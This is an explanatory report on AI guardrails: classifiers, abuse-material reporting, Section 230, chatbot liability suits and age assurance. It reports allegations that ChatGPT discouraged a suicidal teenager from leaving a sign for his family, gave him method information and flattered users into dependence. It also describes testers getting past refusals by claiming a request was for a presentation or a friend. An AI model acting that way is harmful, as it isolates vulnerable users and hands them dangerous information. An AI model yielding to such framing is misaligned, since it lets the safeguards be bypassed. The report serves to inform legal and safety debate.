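# Legal and technical guardrails for AI: child safety, exploitation and discrimination

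## What a guardrail is and who answers for it

A guardrail is a technical measure or a legal duty meant to stop an AI system from causing a particular harm. Examples include a filter that blocks sexual images of children and a statute that lets an injured user sue the manufacturer. Some of the law is much older than the products. Congress passed the main US rule on liability for online content in 1996, and US employment discrimination law dates from the 1960s. This report covers harm to children from chatbots, to people whose photographs are turned into sexual pictures by image tools, and to job applicants and benefit claimants when scoring software treats groups unequally.

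A chatbot is a program that simulates conversation. ELIZA, released in 1966, matched keywords in the user's text to replies that its developer had scripted. ChatGPT, Character.AI and Grok run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and then produce replies that nobody wrote in advance. The older design gave developers more control over the answers, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) points out. Many of the guardrails in this report are meant to restore some of that control. Companies build companion chatbots, such as Replika, specifically to keep up a personal relationship with the user, though many people use general-purpose chatbots in the same way.

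### A message on its way through a chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she would rather not wake up tomorrow. Services differ, but a well-defended one puts her message through roughly seven stages, each of which can miss a real harm or raise a false alarm.

The first stage is her account, where the service has to judge her age from the birth date she entered, an identity document, or an estimate based on her face or behaviour. If it takes her for an adult, every later stage uses adult settings. If it takes a 30-year-old for a child, he loses features and may have to hand over a document to get them back.

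Her message then reaches an input classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories such as "self-harm" and "not self-harm". OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. For images, many companies also use hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of a file and compares it with those of known abuse material. This misses newly generated images because nobody has catalogued them yet. Text classifiers can miss warning signs because, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a single message may look harmless when the pattern across a long conversation does not. A false alarm at this stage could mean that a pupil who asks about the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet* gets a crisis notice instead of help with an essay.

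False alarms are hard to get rid of because real emergencies are rare. In an invented example, one message in a thousand comes from a person in danger, and the classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it catches 950 of the 1,000 real cases and flags 9,990 harmless messages, so about ten flags in eleven are wrong. The company can require stronger evidence before the classifier raises a flag, but the classifier will then miss some of the 950 real cases.

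The model that writes the reply comes next. After the initial training on text, developers fine-tune it with human feedback. People indicate which answers they prefer, and training rewards the model for producing more like them. This is how a model learns to refuse a request for a suicide method and to offer a helpline. It learns a tendency, not a fixed rule, so it may answer the same request when it is presented as fiction, and it may refuse a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds for her work.

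An output classifier checks the model's reply. Amazon, for instance, blocks both exploitative prompts and responses in its consumer products. Checking responses matters most for image tools, where a harmless-sounding request can produce an illegal picture. Any harmful text or image the classifier misses reaches the user. A false alarm can also do harm if the classifier cuts off a supportive answer to someone in distress because the answer mentions suicide.

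The service also logs the exchange and any flags attached to it. If it keeps no log, or if nobody acts on the flags, a girl who returns to the subject every night for a month looks like a new case each time. False alarms harm privacy, because the company stores an intimate conversation in which nothing was wrong, and a stranger may read it.

At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case, and users can appeal. Reviewers can make mistakes, such as dismissing a real plan as a dark joke or banning a novelist over a fictional one.

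In the last stage, the company alerts people outside it. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. It may alert a parent when a teenager is in acute distress, if the parent and child have linked accounts. It reports material involving child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse, through its CyberTipline. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026.

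This stage can go badly wrong, as it did at Amazon. In 2025 the company scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models on them, and it filed 1,098,047 reports of suspected abuse material. Human reviewers later found that 99.60% were false positives, and Amazon retracted all but 4,376. Even a filter that wrongly flags only one item in a thousand would produce more than a million false reports when scanning billions of items.

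None of Amazon's reports identified a suspect or a location, according to The Washington Times (2026), and NCMEC told the Senate that investigators could not act on any of them. The reports also distort the statistics. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI, more than 1.1 million of which came from Amazon's scans. The figure for offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material is a little over 182,000.

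### The legal levers

Two parties can owe legal duties for the same system. The provider makes it available, and the deployer uses it on other people. When a software firm sells a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer who uses it to reject applicants is the deployer. With a consumer chatbot, one company usually fills both roles, and the other party is the user. The law applies to these parties in seven main ways.

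| Lever | How it works | Who usually sets it in motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outright ban | The law forbids a product or a use, whatever safeguards come with it | A regulator or prosecutor |
| Design duty | The provider must build in a feature, such as a notice that the user is talking to a machine | A regulator; under some laws, an injured user |
| Duty to assess and audit | The provider or deployer must test for a named risk and record or publish the result, sometimes through an outside auditor | A regulator |
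| Removal duty | A platform must take unlawful material down within a set time after a notice | The person depicted |
| Product liability | The maker pays for harm caused by a defective design or a missing warning | The injured person or the family |
| Consumer-protection suit | A public authority sues over unfair practices or misleading claims, for instance about safety | A state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission |
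| Anti-discrimination law | Employers, landlords and public bodies may not disadvantage people on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability | The person affected or an equality agency |

Bans, design duties and audits can apply before anyone is hurt. A product liability claim requires an injury and proof that the product caused it, which is difficult to establish for a suicide.

One lawsuit can combine several kinds of legal claim. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after months of conversations on Character.AI, sued the company for product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to The Dispatch. It was an open question whether software that produces words is a "product". In May 2025 the federal judge let the suit go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.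 Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the holding. The parties settled before trial, so no higher court has reviewed that distinction.

Anti-discrimination law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Intentional discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In the classic US case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. This excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company could not show that the diploma was related to the work. The Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful without proof of a racist motive.

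A disparity alone does not settle such a case. Under US employment law, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, and the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative. EU and UK law call a similar concept indirect discrimination. This second idea matters more for software because a scoring model has no motive to prove and may never receive anyone's race or sex as an input. It can still mark people down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women.

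### Section 230 and text that a company's own model writes

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is an obstacle to many lawsuits against online companies. According to a 2023 explainer from the Congressional Research Service, it stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another person provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection covers only other people's content. Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the material counts as a provider of it, and a chatbot's reply is text that the company's own model composed.

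Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section as a congressman, thinks that this settles the matter. In remarks that Reason reprints, he said that Section 230 will not be a defence when ChatGPT creates illegal content. Jess Miers of the trade group Chamber of Progress disagrees. In GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, she argues that the output depends entirely on what the user asks for, so the user should answer for it. Her argument looks strongest when the request itself is wrongful, such as a request for a sexual image of a real person. xAI, the maker of Grok, has taken that position in court by suing a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to make child abuse material, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Other plaintiffs argue that xAI is to blame. Miers's argument looks weak when a user asks an innocent question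 about a neighbour and the model invents a criminal record, because no part of the falsehood came from the user. Another suggestion is that the chatbot might count as its own speaker. The law professor Eugene Volokh objects that if the company were then immune too, the injured person would have nobody to sue.

The closest rulings so far concern advertisements. On the same day in March 2026, a federal judge in California ruled in two suits against Meta over fraudulent investment ads. The judge refused to apply Section 230 in *Bouck*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images, but applied it in *Suddeth*, where they alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. By June the judge had dismissed *Bouck* too, because federal securities law barred the state-law claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements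 to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog.

Most chatbot suits have avoided the question of whether Section 230 applies. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, finds that courts are deciding them on ordinary principles of product liability, negligence, discrimination and defamation. OpenAI won a Georgia defamation case in 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, but Google lost its bid to have a similar case dismissed in Delaware in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Character.AI had not invoked Section 230, and an interviewee in Fortune (2025) took that as a sign that some companies doubt the defence would work. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the point as unsettled in August.

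An answer from the appeal courts may take time. A Ninth Circuit panel held that month that companies denied Section 230 immunity cannot appeal immediately. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) criticises the ruling for prolonging costly litigation. Companies can also plead free speech. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment against a widow's claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

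### Three tests of accountability

A company can have every safeguard described above and still answer to nobody for how well they work. Accountability, as used here, requires an identifiable party with a duty, someone else who can check whether that party has met it, and a consequence for failure. These three tests apply to each case that follows.

Federal law requires US companies to report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it, but not to look for it. By the end of 2025, 78 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report had chosen to use NCMEC's list of 12.1 million hashes. The check on what companies report works fairly well, though, because NCMEC receives the reports and can see how good they are. It named twelve companies, including Amazon's AI division, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, for which more than half of the 2025 reports lacked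 the information needed to work out where the offence took place.

The consequence is the weak part, because the statute provides fines for knowingly failing to report but leaves the contents of a report largely to the company. Companies whose reports were useless got notices from NCMEC, and some also got letters from an alarmed senator. That may have helped, since NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon, xAI and Grindr in early 2026.

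Outsiders can check for some kinds of harm much more easily than others. When a chatbot harms a child in a private conversation, only the child and the provider have the text. OpenAI gives parents no access to their teenagers' chats and alerts them only in rare cases. In several deaths that families blame on chatbots, relatives read the conversations only afterwards.

A person shown undressed in an AI-generated image may never have used the tool or accepted its terms. The image itself is visible evidence, and strangers may see it before she does, as happened with Grok's images of real women. The hard part for her is finding out who made it and getting every copy removed. If the subject was under 18, NCMEC runs a service that sends hashes of such images to platforms that take part voluntarily. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 requests covering over 273,000 images and videos.

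Even the people hurt by a scoring system's unequal treatment may not notice it. A rejected applicant sees one rejection, which might have had a good reason. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the outcomes of thousands of applicants by race, sex or age. The provider or the deployer usually holds the records needed for that comparison, and would be the defendant if it showed unequal treatment.

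## ChatGPT and users in crisis

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices afterwards and found months of conversations with ChatGPT about his wish to die. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. *Litigation Case Study*, by the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, describes the political response. Matthew Raine testified at a US Senate hearing on chatbots, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the harm to Adam, and the Federal Trade Commission sent orders to seven technology companies. A later statute on chatbots and minors, Adam's Law, is named after him.

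No court has yet decided what happened. Nearly everything public about the conversations comes from extracts that the family's lawyers chose, and OpenAI filed its own selection under seal.

### What the family alleges

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* describes a gradual change in Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. He began using it regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. When he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him, ChatGPT treated this as a common way of coping and did not urge him to see a professional. From January 2025, according to the complaint, it also gave him information about suicide methods.

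Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, and ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only the side that Adam let him see. When Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave it and proposed their chat as "the first place where someone actually sees you". Five days before his death, he said he did not want his parents to blame themselves, and ChatGPT offered to draft a note to them. On the last night, he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT answered his question about them.

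In the complaint, Edelson PC also counts 377 of Adam's messages that OpenAI's classifiers flagged, 181 with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April, but none ended a conversation. The classifiers gave his final photograph a score of 0% for self-harm risk. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Adam's age, and by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on the service.

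The trade-off between missed cases and false alarms explains one missed message better than it explains this pattern. Even a threshold of 90% would have produced 23 alerts about the same teenager. If the software judged the photograph without the months of conversation around it, a score of zero would be expected. Discovery, when each side must hand over its records, should show whether the software produced these scores at the time and whether any employee saw them. It may have been nobody's job to look, since the human review procedure OpenAI described in August 2025 dealt with users who planned to harm other people.

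The lawyers blame deliberate choices for all this. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024, days before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI instructed it to stay in the conversation and give users who raised the subject space "to feel heard and understood". In February 2025 the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations". The complaint also alleges that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to beat a Google event, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week.

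OpenAI, however, says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. It is also reasonable for ChatGPT to keep talking with a user in crisis, since a flat refusal could leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to at night, but this does not justify answering questions about self-harm methods. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT refused outright when users asked for the text of a copyrighted book.

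### OpenAI's answer and where the case stands

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted in his last weeks.

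OpenAI's lawyers also argue that Adam broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The filing, which Futurism quotes, attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that the company also claims immunity under Section 230. This case may therefore force a ruling on that immunity, which most chatbot suits have not done.

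The hundred referrals and the family's extracts can both be accurate, because a model that recommends a helpline a hundred times can still give a dangerous answer the next time. The misuse argument seems weaker to me than the argument about earlier risk factors. American product law generally expects makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager might hide his reasons for asking about suicide.

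In February 2026 a judge combined *Raine* with eleven similar cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that some of the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers on 4 August 2026. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organization that represents plaintiffs, announced new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

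### Why safeguards weaken over long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which says that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company gives the example of a model that correctly suggests a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also admits that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is and so fail to block a reply. The statement does not mention Adam, but the example closely resembles what his parents allege.

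OpenAI does not explain the cause there, but the way language models work suggests some likely ones. A model generates each reply by predicting what should follow the conversation so far. Early on, that text is short and closely resembles the examples in the model's safety training. After several hundred intimate messages, it consists mostly of the user's despair and the model's sympathetic answers, so another similar answer becomes the most likely continuation. Models also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them, partly because the people who rate answers during training often prefer agreeable ones. Finally, a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a disclosure made at the start of a very long chat may no longer be included.

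Even if a model's safeguards never weaken, more messages mean more chances for an unsafe reply. Adam's case included 377 flagged messages. If, for illustration, a model handled each one safely 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would give about four unsafe replies on average, and the chance of at least one would be 98%. If it handled each one safely 99.9% of the time, that chance would still be 31%.

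A developer who tests one message at a time will miss failures that emerge only over several turns. According to the law firm Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's single-message tests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when the company later tested it on multi-turn conversations. The firm takes both figures from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor. The two tests used different material, so conversation length may not account for the whole drop.

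### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) set out plans to send sensitive conversations to the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and to introduce parental controls within a month. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as memory, and receive the alerts about acute distress described earlier. The controls work only if a parent knows about the chatbot and sees a reason to set them up.

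OpenAI introduced an equivalent for adults in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets a user name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern.

ChatGPT now also writes short safety summaries to deal with warning signs spread across a long exchange or several chats. The summaries give the model the relevant history when a new message arrives. OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, its default model at the time. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations, so some of them contain errors.

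### How many people are at risk, and how well the model responds

OpenAI has published the best available figures on scale. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026, 0.15% would be 1.35 million people. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve, because these conversations are so rare that a small change in how they are detected can greatly change the total.

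The company measured the model's behaviour in several ways:

| Measure | Result for the updated GPT-5 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult self-harm and suicide conversations | 91% of replies complied with OpenAI's rules | 77% for the August 2025 version |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies to difficult conversations (630 replies) | 52% fewer undesired answers | GPT-4o |
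| Estimate from real traffic | 65% fewer replies that fell short of the rules | Before the update and other new safeguards |
| Difficult long conversations | Over 95% reliability | None given as a number |

OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to draw bad answers, so the 91% compliance score does not imply a 9% failure rate among ordinary users. Still, a bad answer could matter most in these difficult conversations. The company also wrote the rules and built the automated grader. When clinicians judged the same replies, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so compliance is less clearly defined than a percentage suggests.

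Outside testers have reported much worse results, especially when the user appeared to be a teenager. In the summer of 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up accounts as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When the model refused, the testers often got an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. The group then sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface and rated 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. That autumn it sent 120 prompts to two models and rated 63 replies from GPT-5 as harmful, compared with 52 from GPT-4o.

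This conflicts less with OpenAI's claim of improvement than it seems to. The developer interface lacks some of the safeguards in the ChatGPT app, and the company's October figures describe a newer version of GPT-5. The group also used its own judgement of what counts as harmful. Both of its tests are more than a year old and do not cover GPT-5.5 or the current protections for teenagers.

### A defective product or protected speech

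The Raines mainly claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn people of its dangers. They plead each claim under both strict liability and negligence. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, while a maker can be strictly liable even if it took reasonable care.

California law offers two ways to prove a design defect. The first requires that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots (2026)*, in a University of Minnesota law journal, identifies this as the Raines' theory. Parents who let a child use a homework helper would hardly expect it to discuss suicide methods with him. The second test weighs a design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. The copyright refusals help the family under this test because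 they suggest that OpenAI could have made the model stop. The company can reply that ending such conversations would abandon many people whom the chatbot now steers towards help.

The warning claim depends on what OpenAI knew and when. In its August 2025 statement, the company said it had "learned over time" about the weakness in long conversations. If it learned this before April 2025, the family can ask why it did not tell Adam or his parents.

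All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product and that the First Amendment does not protect its replies. Legal experts told the Daily Journal that the First Amendment question could decide *Raine*. The leading decision is the May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over the death of Megan Garcia's son. Character.AI and Google argued that the Constitution protects the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive speech. Judge Anne Conway accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words produced by a language model should count as speech.

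Her preliminary ruling did not settle the constitutional question, and because she is a federal judge in Florida, it does not bind a state court in California. Character.AI and Google ended the case in January 2026 with a settlement that also covered several other families, and they did not disclose its terms. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google was still arguing in another suit in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability.

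### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

A plaintiff who proves a defect must also show that it caused the death. In California, the defect must have been a substantial factor in the death but need not have been the only cause. Many American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, for which the defendant is not liable, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a special duty of care.

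It is hard to establish whether ChatGPT made a user's crisis worse, because people already in distress seek out chatbots. If more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, some will die whatever the model writes, and their chat histories will contain disturbing exchanges. The Raines' lawyers say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, and they attribute this to OpenAI's rule change in February. But he may also have turned to ChatGPT more because his condition was getting worse. One person's history is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Comparing many users before and after the change might be, but OpenAI holds the data.

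The most persuasive evidence is probably the exchange about leaving a sign for someone to find. Adam described a step that might have brought help, and the model advised against it. If the full record confirms this, the family can argue that a different reply would have given his parents a chance to intervene. OpenAI's evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT started the crisis, but it does not rebut the claim that ChatGPT made the crisis worse. A company that knows many vulnerable people use its product can foresee that some will be in Adam's position.

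Such trials can expose a family's private life. In the coordinated litigation over social media, teenagers and companies argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Grieving parents who could face similar questions have a reason to settle, and a settlement leaves open whether the product caused the harm.

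### The state suits

State attorneys general can avoid much of this difficulty, because they can win a consumer-protection suit without proving that the product killed anyone. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October.

The states' central allegation is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite the app's claimed age rating of 12+ or 13+, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and safeguards that users can easily get around. The states describe the model's flattery and imitation of emotion as a means of building dependence, a problem that also arises with companion apps. Other claims concern the collection of children's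 data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents, which has little to do with children.

Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal matters with parents, friends or the authorities, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). This resembles the Raines' account of ChatGPT's replies about Adam's family. The eight suits should not be treated as independent investigations, because the states have the same lawyers and, as Bernard and Hendrix note, large passages of the suits are identical.

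OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The company also says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. Because these figures describe typical use, they do not rule out a small group of teenagers who use ChatGPT for hours a day, as Adam allegedly did.

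OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Levy reports that its safeguards aim to reduce teenagers' exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. The company requires users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. Both the safeguards and the age rules depend on OpenAI knowing the user's age.

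## How a service decides that a user is a child

The easiest way for OpenAI to learn a user's age is to ask for a date of birth, but a 13-year-old who wants the adult version of ChatGPT can enter her mother's. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* calls self-declaration ineffective and credits OpenAI for trying something else. The alternatives are forms of what the industry calls age assurance, which covers any method of establishing a user's age or age band. They differ in how often they misjudge a user's age and how much users have to reveal.

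### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, published in January 2026, describes a model that estimates a user's age from the age they state, how long the account has existed, the hours when it is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. None of these clues is strong alone, since someone who uses the service heavily after four o'clock and often asks about algebra could be a pupil or a maths tutor.

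If the model estimates that the user is under 18, the account moves into ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. The account stays open, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can then verify through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. After verification, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Adults who dislike being profiled can therefore avoid it by verifying, but OpenAI does not offer verification to every account.

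The help page says the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The best public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises. At times the system classed about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million children would have been using the adult version. The figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI may have improved the model since.

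The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes an October 2026 test of whether ChatGPT would move accounts out of its adult version when users behaved like children. The institute is a research group at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families. Its testers registered accounts as adults, then spent a week sending roughly 1,000 prompts about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). No account switched. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13, and ChatGPT answered with remarks about how 13-year-olds develop, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

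This test does not give an error rate. A week is short for a model that relies partly on account history, and a tester's prompts may not much resemble a child's ordinary use. Still, a user who plainly states their age should be the easiest case to identify. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises to place users in the teen version automatically if they state an age between 13 and 17. That may refer only to the age given at registration, but a parent could reasonably expect it to cover an age stated in the chat.

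TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the model also mistook some adults for teenagers and put them in teen mode as the feature rolled out worldwide, and that these adults worried about what getting out would mean for their privacy.

### What moving the threshold does

A prediction model typically gives each account a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it treats the user as a minor. The three settings below are invented examples for a service with 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. At the middle setting, the system correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It therefore treats 10,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors, and a third of the people it flags are adults.

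| Setting | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag only clear cases | 75% | 1% | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Flag on slight suspicion | 97% | 15% | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

Each step down the table protects more children but wrongly flags more adults. Going from the first setting to the middle one wrongly flags about 2.4 more adults for each extra minor caught, and going from the middle to the last wrongly flags about 13. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what happens to a flagged adult. Thirteen may be acceptable if the adult loses some roleplay features until he takes a selfie, but probably isn't if he loses the whole service until he produces a passport.

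The share of users who are minors also affects how many flags are wrong, just as the rarity of real emergencies does for a self-harm classifier. If 1% of the million users were minors, 85% of the middle setting's flags would be wrong. A model that suits a homework app could therefore be a nuisance on a tax-filing site, where few users are minors.

### The alternatives

The main methods compare as follows.

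| Method | Data it uses | Who learns what | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration | A typed date of birth | The service gets an unchecked date | A child types a false one |
| Behavioural prediction | Account history, hours of use, topics | The service profiles every user and gets an estimate | Some adults have teenage habits, and new accounts have little history |
| Identity document | A photo of a passport or licence, often with a selfie | The checking company sees name, face and birth date; the service may get only an age | Children borrow documents, and some adults have none |
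| Face-based estimation | A selfie or short video | The checking company, or only the user's phone, processes the face; the service gets an estimate or a yes or no | People near the cut-off, or who look unusually old or young, get the wrong result |
| Operating-system signal | A birth date or age entered when someone sets up the device | The maker of the operating system holds the date or age; each app gets an age band | The date may be false, the device shared, or the service open in a browser |
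| Cryptographic proof | A digital credential from a body that has checked the user's age | The issuer knows the user's identity; the service learns only that the user is in the band | A child borrows an adult's phone, and some people cannot get a credential |

In the last method, a government office or a bank checks a person's age once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a website requires users to be adults, the phone runs a calculation called a zero-knowledge proof. This lets the website verify that the phone holds a validly signed credential with an early enough birth date, without revealing the date, the name or the credential. In a well-designed system, the issuer does not find out which sites the person visits, and two sites cannot tell that they have the same visitor. In July 2025, the European Commission published a design for an age-verification app that was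 meant to move towards proofs of this kind. The proof does not establish who is holding the phone, so the app still has to tie the credential to its owner with a PIN or a fingerprint.

### How accurate face estimation is

Outsiders know much more about the errors of software that estimates age from faces than about those of ChatGPT's age prediction, because developers submit their face algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, which tests them on photographs of people whose ages it knows. Nobody outside OpenAI can test its prediction model this way.

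*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) cites a mean error of 3.08 years from NIST's testing, which is the average gap between estimated and true age, in either direction. The average varies a lot with the software and the photograph. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which NIST keeps updating, covered 33 algorithms by August 2025. For people aged 18 to 24 in photographs from US immigration offices, the mean error ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. Many algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings, where the lighting is poor and heads are often turned. The mean error of the newest algorithm from Yoti, a British age-check company, rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years. A selfie taken in a dark bedroom is probably more like the border pictures.

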